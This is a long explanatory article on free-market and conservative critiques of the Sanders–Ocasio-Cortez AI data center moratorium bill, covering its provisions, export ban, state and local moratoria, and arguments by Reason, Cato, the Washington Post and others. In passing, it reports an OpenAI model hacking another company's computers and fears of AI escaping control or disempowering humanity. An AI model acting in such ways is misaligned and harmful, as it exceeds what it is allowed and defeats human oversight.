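# Free-market and conservative criticism of the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez AI data center moratorium

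## What the moratorium bill says and who attacked it

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced it in the Senate on 25 March 2026 as S. 4214. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. Free-market and conservative writers have attacked the bill, and the Trump administration, which wants faster construction, opposes it. As of early December 2026, neither chamber has voted on the bill.

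A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. AI data centers do most of their work on specialised chips, mainly graphics processors. Companies use these chips to train AI models, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers using huge amounts of text, images and code, and then to run the finished models for customers. Both require processing capacity, known as compute. Developers have found that training with more compute generally produces a more capable model, and additional users and longer tasks also need more chips. Companies that expect demand to grow therefore build ahead of it. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction* names OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon among the firms behind most of the current building.

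A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. An average American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, so that is roughly 120 megawatts. A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, commonly draws less than 10 kilowatts in an ordinary data center but can draw more than 100 when it holds the newest AI chips. It is hard to remove that much heat with fans, so operators pipe liquid to the chips instead. The bill's definition includes both dense racks and liquid cooling.

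### From a video to two bills

Sanders first called for a national halt in a video on 16 December 2025. Davidson (2025) wrote in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so, and noted that he spoke about employment and children's development but not the climate. Sanders said a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up." By late February, after the mayor of Denver announced a temporary halt to construction in the city, Sanders had expanded his case. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he added land and water use, electricity costs and the fear that AI could escape human control. His argument thus began with AI itself and only later included power bills, and the bill kept that order of priorities. Its sponsors presented it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders,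 *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and stayed there. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) still listed Sanders as the only sponsor at the end of August. Daly reported on the day of the launch that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea.

The House version drew a little more support. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists nine original cosponsors: André Carson, Steve Cohen, Jesús García, Dan Goldman, Adelita Grijalva, Jim McGovern, Terri Sewell, Rashida Tlaib and Bonnie Watson Coleman. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) shows that five more had joined by the end of August: LaMonica McIver, Maxine Waters, Mark DeSaulnier, Shomari Figures and Kweisi Mfume. All fourteen are Democrats. The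 bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and to Foreign Affairs, the latter presumably because of its export provisions.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a nationwide moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill. *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) described him as the most powerful Democrat with authority over energy policy to take that position. Most of his colleagues did not follow. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) quoted the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries: "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment." Four weeks later, *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reported that Pallone was threatening a national halt if Democrats won back the House.

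Democrats won the House and the Senate in November. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reported that data centers also figured in 41 ballot measures across ten states, and that voters backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one. On 17 November, McGovern, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected members urged passage of the bill outside the Capitol (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). Sanders wrote after the election that there were "no more excuses." Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had called for a moratorium.

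Even so, neither bill is likely to become law soon. Both lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that he expected a similar proposal in the new Congress but could not tell how far it would get under divided government. President Trump could veto it, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

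### The definition and the halt

Section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) contains the main provisions, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) repeats them. The definition of a data center covers all the buildings, equipment and fixtures, such as server racks, that one company or a group of companies under common control owns or operates on a single site or on adjoining or otherwise connected sites. A developer could not avoid the definition by splitting a campus into small pieces, because two neighbouring 12-megawatt buildings with one owner count as 24 megawatts.

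Such a site is an AI data center if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale." It also qualifies if its maximum rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack or cool individual components by bringing liquid to them or submerging them in it.

The bill would cover a liquid-cooled 25-megawatt site that runs weather simulations and no AI, because the site exceeds 20 megawatts and has the cooling system described in the equipment test. It would also cover a 5-megawatt site that runs AI models at scale, because the use test has no minimum size. It would not cover an air-cooled 25-megawatt site with 10-kilowatt racks and no AI work, because that site has neither dense racks nor liquid cooling and does not meet the use test.

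The bill does not define "at scale." A commercial chatbot with millions of users surely qualifies, but it is unclear whether a university laboratory with a few dozen chips does. The bill does not expressly authorize any agency to settle the question by regulation.

Under the bill, no work to build or upgrade an AI data center, whether new or existing, may "commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. The word "proceed" means that work already under way would have to stop. The text has no exception for projects with permits or signed contracts, or for military, hospital or university sites. Data centers already in operation could keep running.

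How freely existing data centers could run depends on the meaning of "upgrading," which the bill also leaves undefined. Since the bill counts server racks as part of a data center, swapping old racks for faster ones could well be an upgrade. Replacing a failed server with an identical one probably would not be, though an operator would have no text to rely on. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), refers to construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects," but the bill's wording also covers existing ones.

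### What would end it

The moratorium has no expiry date. It lasts until Congress has enacted one or more laws that "ensure" the following lifting conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity." This is pre-release approval, which one critic, The Dossier, calls censorship.
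- The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers as well as the owners of large technology companies. The law must include policies to prevent job displacement and must share the companies' wealth with the public.
- A data center built or upgraded after the halt does not raise consumers' utility or electricity bills.
- It does not worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment.
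- The communities it would affect have the power to approve or reject it.
- It receives no government subsidy for construction, upgrading or operation.
- It creates union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts that fix terms with unions before work begins.

One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium. Otherwise, it stays in place even if Congress meets every other condition.

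The conditions are demanding. Read literally, the climate condition would rule out almost any site that draws power from a gas plant, and no country has found a policy that fully prevents job displacement. But the conditions are weaker than they appear, because the bill names no court or official to judge whether a new law "ensures" these results. One Congress also cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium by ordinary statute without meeting any of the conditions. In practice, the list states what the sponsors would demand for ending the moratorium, and those demands carry weight because repeal needs a majority in both chambers and a president's signature.

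Section 3 also requires the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a public quarterly report on each AI data center. The reports must cover financing, water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, air quality at the fence line, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs, and agreements over land and utilities. Each must include a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidy. Many existing data centers have had state tax breaks, and the bill does not specify what happens when an operator cannot certify. The secretary may issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term for building during the moratorium.

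### The export ban

Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export of "computing infrastructure hardware" for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to the conditions for lifting the moratorium. The hardware includes semiconductors and anything that contains an integrated circuit, such as computers, network equipment and storage. The ban also covers reexport from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so it would restrict the resale of American chips already abroad.

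To be exempt from the export ban, a country must meet every requirement on the list, from pre-release approval to union labor. The United States would not meet them all on the day the bill took effect, and it is hard to name a country that would. The export ban also has no end date of its own. A law that terminated the moratorium "under this subsection" would let construction resume in the United States but leave the export ban in section 4 in force. Section 4 also uses the term AI data center without defining it, and the bill's definition applies only within section 3.

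### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues that the companies building AI are making decisions about the whole society without voters having any part in them. In his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he warned of tens of millions of lost jobs, teenagers turning to AI companions, mass surveillance, political deepfakes, higher electric bills and a real chance of human extinction. He cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 65 percent opposed new data centers in their community, and he blamed Congress's inaction on more than $185 million of political spending by the industry. Ocasio-Cortez put more weight on harms already under way. In the launch announcement, she pointed to the immigration agency ICE using AI to surveil Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising power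 bills, and blamed them all on the lack of federal law. The bill's findings cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. They also cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as open to slowing down, and include both men's condition that other countries slow down too. The sponsors address that condition in section 4, which would withhold American hardware from countries that do not adopt similar safeguards.

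A halt to construction slows AI only indirectly, because companies can keep training models in the data centers they already have. In August and September Sanders turned to direct limits on AI itself. In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. He cited new viruses that researchers had made with AI, an OpenAI model that had hacked another company's computers, and each firm's earlier promise to stop or delay if its safeguards could not keep up with the risks. He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* judged such legislation unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

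On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a separate bill, which they unveiled on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass. Both bills would require federal approval of AI, but the September bill would regulate the development of models and not the construction of data centers.

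### The critics

The free-market and conservative attacks on the moratorium bill came from outlets with different backers. *Reason*, which disputes that the halt would help consumers, is a libertarian magazine published by the nonprofit Reason Foundation. The foundation runs on donations, some of which have come from foundations linked to the Koch family. The Blaze, a conservative news and commentary site founded by the broadcaster Glenn Beck, now belongs to Blaze Media. The Dossier is a subscription newsletter by the journalist Jordan Schachtel, who writes from the right and is deeply suspicious of government power. Since early 2025, the Washington Post's opinion pages have followed an instruction from the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, to defend personal liberties and free markets. Bezos also founded Amazon, one of the largest builders of data centers, and the bill's findings single him out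 by name. The Center for Data Innovation is a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology. It belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose donors include large technology companies.

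## Reason: harm to consumers and loss of local choice

A day after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium bill, Jack Nicastro argued in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* that it would harm Americans rather than protect them. His economic argument was that ordinary people already benefit from AI. He also argued that the towns and states where companies want to build data centers should decide whether to accept them.

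### Profits and bystanders

Reason had first replied to Sanders in December 2025, after his video. Sanders feared that investors would make large profits and that machines would take people's jobs. *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* treated both as signs of success, since investors profit when they put capital to good use and businesses buy machines largely to save labor.

Nicastro built on this argument in March, writing that Sanders assumes only the owners of large technology companies will benefit. He argued that AI companies earn their revenue "by offering consumers a service worth more than its price," so they do well only if their customers do too.

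Economists call the customer's gain consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would pay minus the price. If an accountant would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that costs her $20, her surplus is $30. If the company spends $12 a month to serve her, it makes $8, so she gets most of the $38 in value that the sale creates. Nicastro is right that a company can grow rich without making its customers poorer.

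A moratorium would reduce that surplus even though existing data centers could keep running. If demand grew while capacity stayed nearly fixed, companies would have to raise prices or limit use. At $30 a month, the accountant would lose $10 of her surplus to the company, and a student who would pay at most $25 would cancel. Firms that already own data centers could therefore earn more from each remaining customer during a halt, contrary to Sanders's aims. Nicastro does not mention this effect, though it helps his case. More efficient software could reduce the pressure on prices and use, but more efficient chips would do little if the bill's ban on "upgrading" covers new server racks.

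His argument is weaker on external costs, which fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. If serving the accountant did $45 of damage to a data center's neighbors, for instance through noise or exhaust from backup generators, society would be $7 worse off, even though she and the company would both still gain. Profit shows that a service is worth more than the company spends on it, but not that it is worth more than its total cost, including harm to others.

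Nicastro dismisses the local harms as "relatively minor inconveniences," but other free-market writers take them more seriously. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) calls some of the opposition exaggerated and hostile to growth, but accepts that residents may fairly ask about noise, water, air emissions, electricity bills and tax breaks, and that secrecy around some projects has deepened distrust. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, grants that water use is a legitimate issue in some regions and adds that golf courses use far more in total, though that comparison doesn't address local shortages.

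The harms that worry the sponsors most are also third-party costs. In an incident Sanders cited in his August letter, an OpenAI model hacked the computers of a company that had no part in the transaction between OpenAI and its customers. A dangerous enough model could harm people who had never used AI. Nicastro says only that Sanders "unjustifiably predicts" the costs of AI, and does not explain why the predictions are wrong. Consumer surplus gives people who think a catastrophe is even slightly likely little reason to change their minds.

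When software replaces a bookkeeper, her employer saves her wages and may pass some of the saving on to its customers. Total wealth can rise while she becomes poorer. Reason can therefore be right that automation is a mark of productive investment even if Sanders is right that she may see none of the gain. They disagree mainly about whether the government should do something for her, and the bill would hold up data center construction until the government does.

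Large third-party costs do not by themselves justify a ban. Economists usually recommend making the company pay for the damage, or limiting the damage directly, and letting it build if the project is still worthwhile. This works for noise, water, and much of the cost of expanding the grid. It works badly for harms too large for any company to pay for, and the sponsors base their case for halting construction first on such harms.

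Nicastro also wrote that Sanders overlooks the "tremendous costs of the stagnation he proposes," but gave no figure. The December article put worldwide investment in AI infrastructure at about $7 trillion, with 40 percent, or roughly $2.8 trillion, in the United States. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, cited research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that AI-related investment added more to economic growth in 2025 than information technology had during the dot-com boom. The bill would stop sites already under construction, so some of this spending would end at once.

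The longer-run loss depends on whether the data centers would have paid off. Reason's December article conceded that skeptics "credibly argue" the boom is a bubble. If so, a halt would spare investors some bad projects. A free-market writer would reply that investors are risking their own money and should decide for themselves.

### Who owns the shares

Nicastro also argued that Americans profit from AI as shareholders as well as customers. He wrote that "virtually every American with a retirement account" gains from owning part of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Oracle. This is probably true as worded, because most retirement savings are in funds that hold hundreds of large companies, and these six are among the largest.

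However, only 54.3 percent of Americans have such an account, according to Federal Reserve data in Particle.news' *Fed Survey Finds $1 Million Retirement Accounts Remain Rare*. A similar share, 58 percent of families, owned stocks directly or through any kind of fund in the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, up from 53 percent in 2019 (Beren, 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). The median holding in the bottom half was just $12,600.

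Households with small holdings gain little when share prices rise. If a quarter of that $12,600 were in Nicastro's six companies, a 20 percent rise in their shares would add $630. Most of the gains go to wealthier shareholders. American households held $67.8 trillion in shares at the end of 2025, and the richest tenth owned about 87 percent of it, according to Federal Reserve figures in Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The average household in that tenth therefore owned about 60 times as much stock as the average household outside it.

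Nicastro refutes the claim that only a few billionaires gain from AI, but his evidence does not answer the milder complaint that the gains are very unequal. The condition that the companies' wealth be shared before the moratorium is lifted addresses that complaint. Consumer surplus is a better answer to Sanders than retirement accounts, because even a family with no shares benefits from AI if it uses a cheap or free chatbot.

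### Loudoun County's money

Jennifer Huddleston, who studies technology policy at Cato, cited Loudoun County, Virginia, to Nicastro as an example of how data centers benefit towns. The county, west of Washington, has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. She said the county had noted that data center revenue helped it cut the car tax.

Budget figures support her claim. Data centers will supply 45 percent of all local taxes in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), which draws on data from county offices. They also account for 69 percent of the growth in tax revenue. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* cited county records showing more than 250 data centers that contribute more than $1 billion.

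The Blue Ridge Leader reported that Loudoun taxes vehicles at $3.09 per $100 of value in 2026 and plans to cut the rate to $2.94 in 2027. The rate for data center equipment stays at $4.15. The owner of a $30,000 car pays $927 in 2026, $318 less than at the data center rate.

The tax revenue comes with drawbacks. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, reported in *Data Centers in Loudoun* that the county's power demand had risen from 1 gigawatt in 2018 to 5.33 gigawatts in 2025, nearly a quarter of the utility Dominion Energy's load in Virginia. Data centers' use of drinking water tripled in four years to 952 million gallons. That is roughly what 8,700 average American households use, at about 300 gallons a day each, which is noticeable but not alarming in a county of more than 400,000 people. The growth in power demand is more serious because the lines and plants that serve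 Loudoun also serve people who get none of its tax revenue.

Loudoun's officials worry about depending on one industry. In 2023 they set up a reserve fund with a target of 10 percent of yearly data center tax revenue, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Juli Briskman, a county supervisor, told News From The States that the revenue had helped Loudoun "fully fund our schools," but that the county had become "fiscally over reliant on data centers" and residents did not see a fair balance. A summary on Reason's *data centers* page noted the lower taxes and school funding, and said that by late November the board had paused new approvals "anyway."

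That decision supports Nicastro's argument that communities should choose for themselves, since a county with decades of experience weighed the benefits against the costs and did so. But it weakens his argument about the benefits, because the county that Reason offered as proof of them has decided, at least for now, that it has enough data centers.

Nicastro argues that AI companies profit when their customers profit, "unless they're being subsidized by taxpayers," and he says the bill would "rightly outlaw" such subsidies, the only part of it he praises. Virginia, Loudoun's state, exempts data center equipment from sales tax, which cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. The original projection was $1.54 million a year. Taxpayers across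 Virginia thus help pay for an industry whose local taxes go largely to a few counties. The Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* reported that legislators this year kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers, which could raise up to $600 million a year.

The bill does not define "government subsidy," so it is uncertain whether it would abolish Virginia's exemption. Reason might not want the exemption abolished, since in another summary on its data center page it complains that politicians are trying to shut data centers out of "run-of-the-mill tax exemptions." Many economists oppose sales taxes on any business equipment, because the buyer passes the tax on and customers then pay tax on a tax. On that view, an exemption is sound policy if every industry gets it, but one given only to data centers is a subsidy.

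### Who gets to decide

Nicastro's other main argument was that a national halt "robs Americans of the right to choose what best suits their neighborhoods." Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, told him the bill would strip communities and states of their long-standing role in deciding what gets built within their borders. In Frazier's view, the federal government leads on innovation and national priorities, while states control the local effects of infrastructure through their powers over land use, zoning and energy sites.

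The bill's text supports Frazier on the halt itself. Section 3 would still let a town refuse a data center but not accept one. A former mill town whose residents wanted the tax revenue would have to wait for Congress.

The community approval condition in the U.S. Senate text would give many towns more power to refuse data centers after the halt than they have today. Nicastro lists this condition early in his article but does not mention it when he discusses local choice. He writes that towns whose residents do not want data centers already "have the power to ensure just this," which is wrong for many places.

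A town gets its powers from its state, which can withhold them or take them away. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* notes that a city needs authority under state law to adopt a moratorium, and that West Virginia passed a law last year that blocks local limits on data centers. In Texas, cities can generally zone land but counties cannot. When Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, a developer sued for $100 million and the commissioners repealed it after two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. In North Carolina, another developer is suing Chatham County over its moratorium. The developer says it had spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed in writing that the zoning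 allowed the project.

The bill would make it easier for communities to refuse data centers but harder to accept them. It requires community approval but does not define an "affected" community, so a neighboring town might be able to block a project that the host town wants. Even with that approval, a town could not offer a tax break to attract a developer or accept a site built without the union agreements that the bill requires.

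Supporters of a moratorium say they want to protect local authority. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends a clause that would let states and towns set stricter rules than the federal ones and bar federal agencies from overriding their reviews of land use or water. The clause would make federal law a minimum, so a town could not choose less regulation.

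Critics and sponsors disagree about what the bill is for. If the problem is noise or a strained water supply, nearby residents know most about it and should decide, as Frazier says. But a town that welcomes a data center takes a risk on behalf of everyone else if the problem is an AI system that escapes control. Cato's position shows how hard it is to separate the two issues. Its writers hold that AI policy "should largely be a federal issue" because AI crosses state lines, but that data centers are a local matter, so a federal halt would be an "extraordinary reach" into decisions about individual plots of land. The sponsors want to control AI through those land decisions. A critic who thinks AI needs federal rules can consistently reject that method, but still has to propose another one.

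Local governments have already begun restricting data centers without waiting for Congress. Nicastro pointed to Prince George's County, Maryland, which stopped issuing data center permits in September 2025 after more than 20,000 people signed a petition. Atlanta has required special permits since late 2024. At the bill's launch, Ocasio-Cortez counted more than 100 communities in 12 states with a local moratorium, in which a town, county or city temporarily halts data center construction. Cato put the figure at 116 municipalities by the end of June. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved toward a pause. Nicastro took this trend as proof that towns can protect themselves, while Ocasio-Cortez took it as evidence of public demand for a national halt.

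### Maine and New York

If Reason and Cato object mainly to federal interference, they should object less when a state acts. Events in two states made it possible to check this within months of the bill's introduction.

Maine's legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have barred state agencies and municipalities from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The House passed it 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). The bill would also have created a council to recommend permanent rules.

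Reason opposed the moratorium from the start. The title of Nicastro's 3 April article, *Maine Bill Proves States Are Capable of Adopting Bad Data Center Policies* (2026), accepts a state's right to decide but condemns Maine's decision. A week later, in *A.I. NIMBYs* ("not in my backyard"), Suderman (2026) called the opposition to data centers "mostly incoherent." He cited the economic growth and well-paid manual jobs they bring, and was amused by an Ohio woman who used ChatGPT every night to help her fight a data center near her home. Her case does not prove much, because a person can use a service and still object to the site of the building that runs it, just as people who fly object to new runways.

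The argument for local choice came up in Maine, chiefly from the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* quoted Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, as saying the bill would "deprive local communities of the opportunity to compete for investment and jobs." The argument also led Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, to veto the bill on 24 April. In her letter, quoted in Budion (2026), *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill made no exception for a project planned for a former mill in the town of Jay, which had "strong local support from its host community and region." Mills thus accepted Frazier's objection for one town but rejected Reason's general view of data centers.

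The legislature did not override Governor Mills's veto. She signed a separate law that bars data centers from state business incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, and told Newsday that she would set up a council to study their effects. Maine therefore has no statewide moratorium, leaving the decision to its towns. *Local officials look to pause data center development after state moratorium veto* (Budion, 2026) reported that several towns were working on their own bans by May.

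New York went further and imposed the first statewide moratorium in the country. On 4 June its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, did not sign it. On 14 July she instead issued Executive Order 62, which pauses discretionary environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more while the state studies their effects. Her office says the pause will last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order itself sets no such limit. The federal bill has no such limit either, though a governor can end an executive order on her own.

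Tosin Akintola criticized the order the same day in Reason's *New York becomes the first state to ban new data centers* (2026). He objected mainly to what developers would have to pay for once the pause ended. A state agency will help towns negotiate community funds for things like childcare and school programs, and unions will get a say in hiring and wages. Under a separate fund, which Akintola called a "slush fund," developers may have to pay in advance for grid improvements and contribute to an insurance pool. Any power plants they finance must fit the state's clean energy goals, including 70 percent renewable electricity by 2030, a target state officials admit they will probably miss.

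The December article predicted something like this when it warned that Sanders had found a "veto point". It argued that because every data center needs land and a permit, officials who can refuse the permit can demand money for it. Some of New York's demands are more justified than that warning suggests. Charging a company for the grid improvements its data center needs covers a cost that other customers might otherwise pay. But a charge for childcare is closer to a price for permission, because it is not linked to damage the data center causes.

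Other free-market groups were equally hostile to New York's moratorium. Thierer predicted lost investment, jobs and tax revenue, and suggested that AI companies might offer New Yorkers a degraded service or add a surcharge. That last prediction is doubtful for a single state, because a chatbot used in Buffalo can run on servers in Ohio. It would be far more plausible under a national halt. City Journal's *New York's Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, said the order amounted to telling companies to "build somewhere else." The immediate loss may be small. Akintola cited a Pew Research Center count of 148 data centers in the state in February, with only six more planned.

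There is no sign that Hochul will end the pause early. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that she was still negotiating broader legislation when she signed the order, so permanent rules may replace it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, later took a similar step. In August he told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until the state completed an audit.

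None of these critics accepted a state's decision just because a state had made it. Cato was the most explicit, writing that "state and federal government intrusion" both make it harder for communities to find the right balance. Its position leaves the choice with towns, but other critics also object to local restrictions. After Montgomery County, Maryland, paused permit applications in June, *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation's parent, ITIF, criticized the county's reasons and said the county should hold developers to their promises instead of prohibiting construction. City Journal had compared New York's bill to the state's fights over housing, in which "localities can stifle development for their own political purposes" to the detriment of the wider public.

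Reason's writers are divided on local control. In March Nicastro defended a town's right to refuse data centers. The December article had noted with approval that Congress limited local control over cell towers in the 1990s, and credited those limits with giving Americans good reception almost everywhere. Applying that precedent to data centers would take the decision away from towns so that more data centers could be built.

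The two views are compatible if local choice is a second-best option. A libertarian who would prefer to let landowners build as they like can still favor a local ban over a national one, because a developer can move to the next county and the town that refused loses the tax revenue. A national halt would prevent that move. But this defense works only while enough places allow data centers, and the number is shrinking. Reason reported that voters approved local bans in November, often in towns where nobody had proposed a data center. The magazine has considered preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides local rules, and noted that states have used it successfully to get housing built. It concluded that data centers are too unpopular for preemption to be likely.

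## The Washington Post and the Center for Data Innovation: the wrong remedy

Reason's writers argued mostly about who gains from AI and who should choose where companies build. The Washington Post's editorial board and the Center for Data Innovation argued instead that the moratorium bill's sponsors exaggerate the harms of AI and data centers, and that halting construction would not cure those harms anyway. These two claims need separate tests, because a halt may do little about even a real harm.

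### The editorials

The Post called Sanders's proposal his "worst idea yet" and his "dumbest idea" in two separate editorials. "Bernie Sanders's Worst Idea Yet" appeared on 11 February 2026, six weeks before there was a bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the board published it on a Wednesday, and Gairola (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Questions Jeff Bezos' Motives Over Amazon's $200 Billion AI Spending*, dated Sanders's reply to Thursday 12 February. "Bernie Sanders Doubles Down on His Dumbest Idea" followed on 25 March, the day he announced the bill, according to Common Dreams' *What's Happened to the WaPo Opinion Page Since Bezos Took the Wheel?*

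In February the Post's editorial board accused Sanders and other politicians of "fearmongering" about water and the environment and of "AI doomerism." It said Sanders should "be ecstatic about how much AI can help workers." In March it called him "the leading Luddite of the 2020s," after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

Sanders answered in February that Jeff Bezos owns the Post and that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on AI and robotics. "What a surprise," he wrote. The conflict of interest is real. Paul Farhi, a Post reporter for 35 years, wrote in Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026) that he could find no editorial or column against data center construction in the previous six months. The page disclosed Bezos's interest only sometimes, including in the February editorial but not in one on 8 June that attacked politicians for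 opposing new projects. Farhi added that the Post's news reporters covered the drawbacks of data centers and consistently disclosed the connection. The conflict gives readers good reason to check the editorial board's claims, but it does not make those claims false.

A guest column the Post ran in March argued that opposition to data centers would leave the benefits of AI to the wealthiest. This is plausible, because a company with a fixed number of chips would serve a bank with a large contract before a student on the free version, so free users would probably lose access first. Some on the left agree. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* called a moratorium "a massive strategic blunder" that would probably concentrate wealth further. However, AI with today's abilities would probably keep getting cheaper during a halt, while the newest and largest models became scarce.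 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling at least ninefold a year, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from smaller models.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine and news site, made many of the same points. Caruso (2026), in *The data center panic is built on distortions, myths, and lies*, went further than the Post and denied that the opposition has any basis in evidence. Washington Examiner's *Data center bans don't protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026) was milder. It called the wish to protect communities "understandable" but argued that a blanket ban harms them. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good*, an editorial answering Sanders's original call, made the most distinctive argument. It held that the leading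 country will set the world's rules for AI, so a country that slows down also loses influence over safety. If so, a halt would work against the sponsors' own aims, though this depends on whether rivals would overtake the United States.

### Omaar's three charges

The Center for Data Innovation replied to the bill with a short statement by Hodan Omaar, a senior policy manager, titled *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*. Omaar charged that the bill's authors "started with the moratorium" and then collected enough fears to build support for it.

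Sanders called for a halt first and added most of his reasons over the next three months, which fits her account. But a politician who was still learning about the subject might do the same, and raising a concern late doesn't make it less valid. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposes the moratorium but considers Sanders's worry about AI sincere. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she cited his conversations with Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent figures who warn that AI could cause human extinction.

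Omaar next accused Sanders of inconsistency for describing technology billionaires as self-interested and untrustworthy while relying on their warnings in his bill. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because a company head who warns that his own product is dangerous gives regulators a reason to restrict it. His warning therefore deserves more weight than his advertising. *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, a Substack post defending the bill, interprets the quotations this way and notes that the bill prints the speakers' net worth next to their words. The bill's findings also quote Hinton, an academic who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

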